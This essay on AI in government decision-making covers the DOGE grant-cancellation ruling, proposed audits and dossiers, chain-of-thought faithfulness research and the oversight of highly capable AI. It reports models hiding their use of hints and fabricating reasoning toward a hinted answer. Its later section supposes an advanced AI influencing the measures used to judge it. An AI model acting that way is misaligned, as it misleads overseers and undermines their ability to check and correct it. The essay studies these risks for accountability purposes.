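A recent American case shows what can happen without these rules. In early 2025, two employees of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, used ChatGPT to help choose which humanities grants to cancel. They asked it to say in under 120 characters whether each grant related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that they never told the chatbot how they defined DEI. They also acknowledged that they hadn't examined the applications, according to CBS News' *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"*.

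The government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. In May 2026 a federal judge ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026) that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. She also found that DOGE had no legal authority to make the decision.

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination, but Judge McMahon called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" (quoted in PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*). *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) explains that the judge attributed the classifications to the government because DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers.

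DOGE put the acting chairman's signature on the agency's cancellation letters, so the signature was weak evidence that an official had considered the cancellations. A law that requires an official to approve an AI's proposal should therefore also require evidence that the official considered it, such as written reasons or a record of the alternatives.

The ruling came from a trial court, and the cancellations would probably have been just as unlawful if DOGE's staff had made the list by hand. Still, using ChatGPT may have helped the people who sued, since Ascher points out that the blunt exchanges with it were unusually clear evidence of the government's motives. He recommends that agencies use language models only when accountable officials can meaningfully check the work.

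Court review also took about a year. McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters but didn't require it to pay the money immediately. A scholar who had taken unpaid leave to write a book could go that whole year without the money, even after winning the case.

### The scrutable state

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that AI could make government easier to oversee. Governments need experts to deal with complicated technology, but the more they rely on experts, the harder it is for anyone else to follow their decisions. During a technical case about air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

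Courts responded by checking procedures, and the procedures multiplied. One recent change to a single number in an American air quality standard took three years, attracted 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page explanation.

In a "scrutable" state, outsiders can understand why officials made a decision and who was responsible. Caputo thinks AI could make this much easier. In the threshold example, a legislator's assistant could ask an AI system what would happen if evaluations cost twice as much, or if the regulator left out its oldest data. A court could ask which objections the regulator had failed to answer. Both would examine the substance of the decision as well as the paperwork.

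How much an AI should do depends on the kind of decision. Caputo is most optimistic about using AI for large numbers of routine cases, such as disability benefit claims, where officials apply fairly clear criteria. In technical rule-making, AI can organise the evidence but can't remove scientific uncertainty. On questions of value, such as how to balance drug safety against patients' access to new drugs, he thinks AI should explain the choice and leave the decision to people. The threshold example involves both technical questions and questions of value, which is why the guiding principle matters so much.

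One of three legal changes Caputo proposes would require an agency to keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system it relies on to make rules or decide individual cases. The dossier would record the system's purpose, data, test results, known weaknesses and later changes, and name the people responsible for it.

The agency would also have to announce and explain any update that significantly changed the system's results or reasoning. Suppose a new version of the AI raises the recommended threshold from 50 to 58 on the same evidence. If the agency adopts 58 automatically, it has changed the rule without telling anyone.

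Finally, courts would presume that the technical parts of a decision were reasonable if the AI had passed a proper audit. A challenger could still win by finding a specific fault, such as bias that the audit missed. The auditors could include inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office and units inside agencies.

A fair objection is that this adds even more paperwork. Caputo replies that one audit can cover thousands of decisions, so the resources needed for oversight should grow more slowly than the complexity of government. He accepts that the proposal fails if this is false. He considers the dossier and audits practical now, but regards full review of whether an agency reached the right answer as speculative.

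Keeping auditors independent is also difficult. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from being removed by the president. An auditor inside the executive branch may hesitate to fail a system that the White House likes. The Government Accountability Office is a safer choice for controversial audits because it reports to Congress.

### Do an AI's stated reasons show why it decided?

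Administrative law requires agencies to give their real reasons for a decision, so it matters whether an AI system can do the same. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2025 Caputo suggested that monitoring this reasoning, along with other techniques, might let overseers learn more about a model than they can about human officials. In a more cautious 2026 article, he warns that a model may produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

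*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that this happens often. In one experiment, researchers inserted a suggested answer into the question. Models usually chose that answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another case, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It worked backwards and invented arithmetic that led to 4.

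Barez and colleagues want a faithful explanation to meet four conditions: each step should affect the answer, the answer should depend on the steps, the explanation should include every important cause, and the reasoning should be sound. A model that uses a hint without mentioning it fails at least the third condition, however sensible its explanation looks.

Both of those models date from early 2025, and some researchers think tests with hints exaggerate the problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) notes that models trained to reason are more faithful than others, but still far from perfect. Chains of thought also tend to be more faithful when the model needs them to do the task, according to research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). This is more encouraging for a long calculation about thresholds than for a one-line verdict on a grant. Barez and colleagues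 still recommend reading chains of thought to monitor models, as long as nobody treats them as sufficient proof.

People's explanations are unreliable too, as Caputo points out. But a regulator can rerun an AI system with different information, which it can't do with an official. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes a test that changes the factors given as decisive in a model's explanation and checks whether the model's answer changes as expected.

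Suppose the AI recommends a threshold of 50 instead of 60 and gives three recent incidents as the reason. The regulator could remove the incidents from the file and rerun the same version of the AI several times. If the AI keeps recommending 50, the incidents probably weren't the reason. If it switches to 60, they mattered, although something it didn't mention may have mattered as well.

The head of the regulator can also protect herself by relying on reasons she can check. If the 200 past results justify a threshold of 50, she can defend that choice in court even if the AI had a hidden reason for recommending it. This works only while people can still follow the evidence.

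### When the checks fail together

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, imagines an AI system, far more capable than any human institution, that is given authority over a limited area, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. People can suspend or replace it, and they must renew its mandate regularly. He also assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job, so the problems he finds don't depend on it rebelling.

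He compares this with a central bank. The bank publishes minutes, its governor answers questions from legislators, and politicians can eventually appoint a new governor, so the other checks can keep working if one fails. If the minutes are vague, legislators can still question the governor. If the answers are poor, politicians can still see that inflation is too high and choose somebody else.

All three checks depend on people who can judge the bank's performance for themselves. If no one can understand an AI's reasoning, neither publishing it nor making the AI answer questions will help. Officials could still dismiss the AI, but they wouldn't know when they should. Adding more human reviewers would achieve little, much as a second copy of an AI tool tends to miss the same faults as the first.

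Rost thinks better institutions could solve some of the problems. Several AI systems could check one another, for example, and courts could enforce limits on each one's mandate. But he identifies two problems that institutional design can't solve.

Handing government decisions to AI may conflict with public reason, the idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls that governments should justify their power with reasons citizens can understand and reasonably accept. Better research tools might reveal an AI's hidden reasoning, but that wouldn't help if the reasoning were too complex for any human to understand. The AI could offer a simpler version, but citizens would have to trust that it matched the real reasoning.

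The other concerns freedom. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are dominated whenever somebody has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that person is kind and never uses it. The usual remedy is to narrow an institution's powers or replace its leaders. But here the power comes from AI's greater ability, and a new committee of humans would be at the same disadvantage. Rost concludes that political theory needs a new account of what justification and control would mean in this situation.

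Critics might say that Rost assumes his conclusion, since an AI defined as incomprehensible will obviously fail a test of comprehensibility. Rost replies that his framework isn't rigged, because it gives mixed results for existing institutions. This only partly answers the objection, because a test can be fair to central banks and still have only one possible result for a superintelligence. His argument is most useful as a warning about what people lose if AI reasoning ever becomes impossible to follow.

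People can also check some answers without knowing how anyone found them. Most people couldn't find the two prime factors of a very large number, but they could confirm a proposed pair by multiplying them on a computer. An AI could likewise earn authority through a good track record. Rost considers this the most promising route, though he worries that a highly capable AI could influence the measures people use to judge it. A track record also works poorly for rare disasters, because ten years without an AI-assisted biological attack could mean either that the threshold was right or that everyone was lucky.

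Rost (2026) applies similar tests to six current arrangements in a companion paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. He notes that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding the system. The American drug regulator can recall an AI medical device, for example, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute can't block a release. The ratings are his own, and he says they can't separate the effects of weak institutions from those of more capable AI. Still, they suggest that legislators should secure the power to stop a system early, and make its authority expire unless somebody renews it.

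### Who hears an appeal against a shared body?

Caputo's rules rely on a legislature to give instructions and a court to check them. A body run jointly by governments, companies and civil society might have neither. If such a body set the screening threshold for all its members, its founding agreement would have to supply the guiding principle. Major questions should probably go back to the member governments, since voters can remove at least some of them.

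Responsibility would also be harder to assign. In the humanities case, DOGE chose the tool, wrote the prompt and adopted the results. In a shared body, a company might supply the AI, government delegates might set the criterion, and the body's staff might approve the answer, so each could blame the others. The founding agreement should name the official who makes the final decision and make the body answerable for it.

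If members must agree unanimously on the reviewers, one member can prevent appeals from being heard by blocking appointments. The United States did this at the World Trade Organization, blocking new appointments until, in December 2019, the appeals body had too few members to take cases. Letting companies choose the reviewers would allow them to pick who judges them.

ICANN's independent review process is a partial model for appeals. Someone harmed by a breach of ICANN's bylaws can ask for a review by three panellists. The claimant and ICANN each choose one, and those two choose the third. This is fair between two sides, but a large AI company would appear often and learn which panellists tended to favour it. A shared AI body could instead assign reviewers by lottery from a pool approved by separate majorities of governments, companies and civil society groups. Reviewers would stay in the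 pool until they were replaced, so no group could shut down appeals by refusing to vote. Their technical staff should use AI from a supplier other than the one whose proposal is under review.

The right to appeal may help companies more than the public. A developer knows when its model has exceeded the threshold and can hire lawyers to object. A patient whose hospital suffers an AI-assisted attack may never learn that the model used in it fell just below the threshold. If she does, she would still have to show that a full evaluation would have prevented the attack. Letting patient groups challenge a threshold before anyone gets hurt would reduce this imbalance. AI agents could help people write objections, but reviewers would need to know that the objections reflected those people's views.

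She might also find that no court will hear her case. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, victims sued in the United States, but an appeals court ruled in 2016 that the UN was immune. Governments that gave a shared AI body similar immunity would need to create a tribunal that could order compensation, and a fund to pay it.

A simpler solution is for the shared body to recommend a threshold and for each country's regulator to adopt or reject it. The patient could then challenge her country's regulator in its courts, and the regulator couldn't excuse itself by blaming the shared body or its AI. But countries might end up with different thresholds, and this would do little for people whose courts are weak or whose government has no AI regulator.
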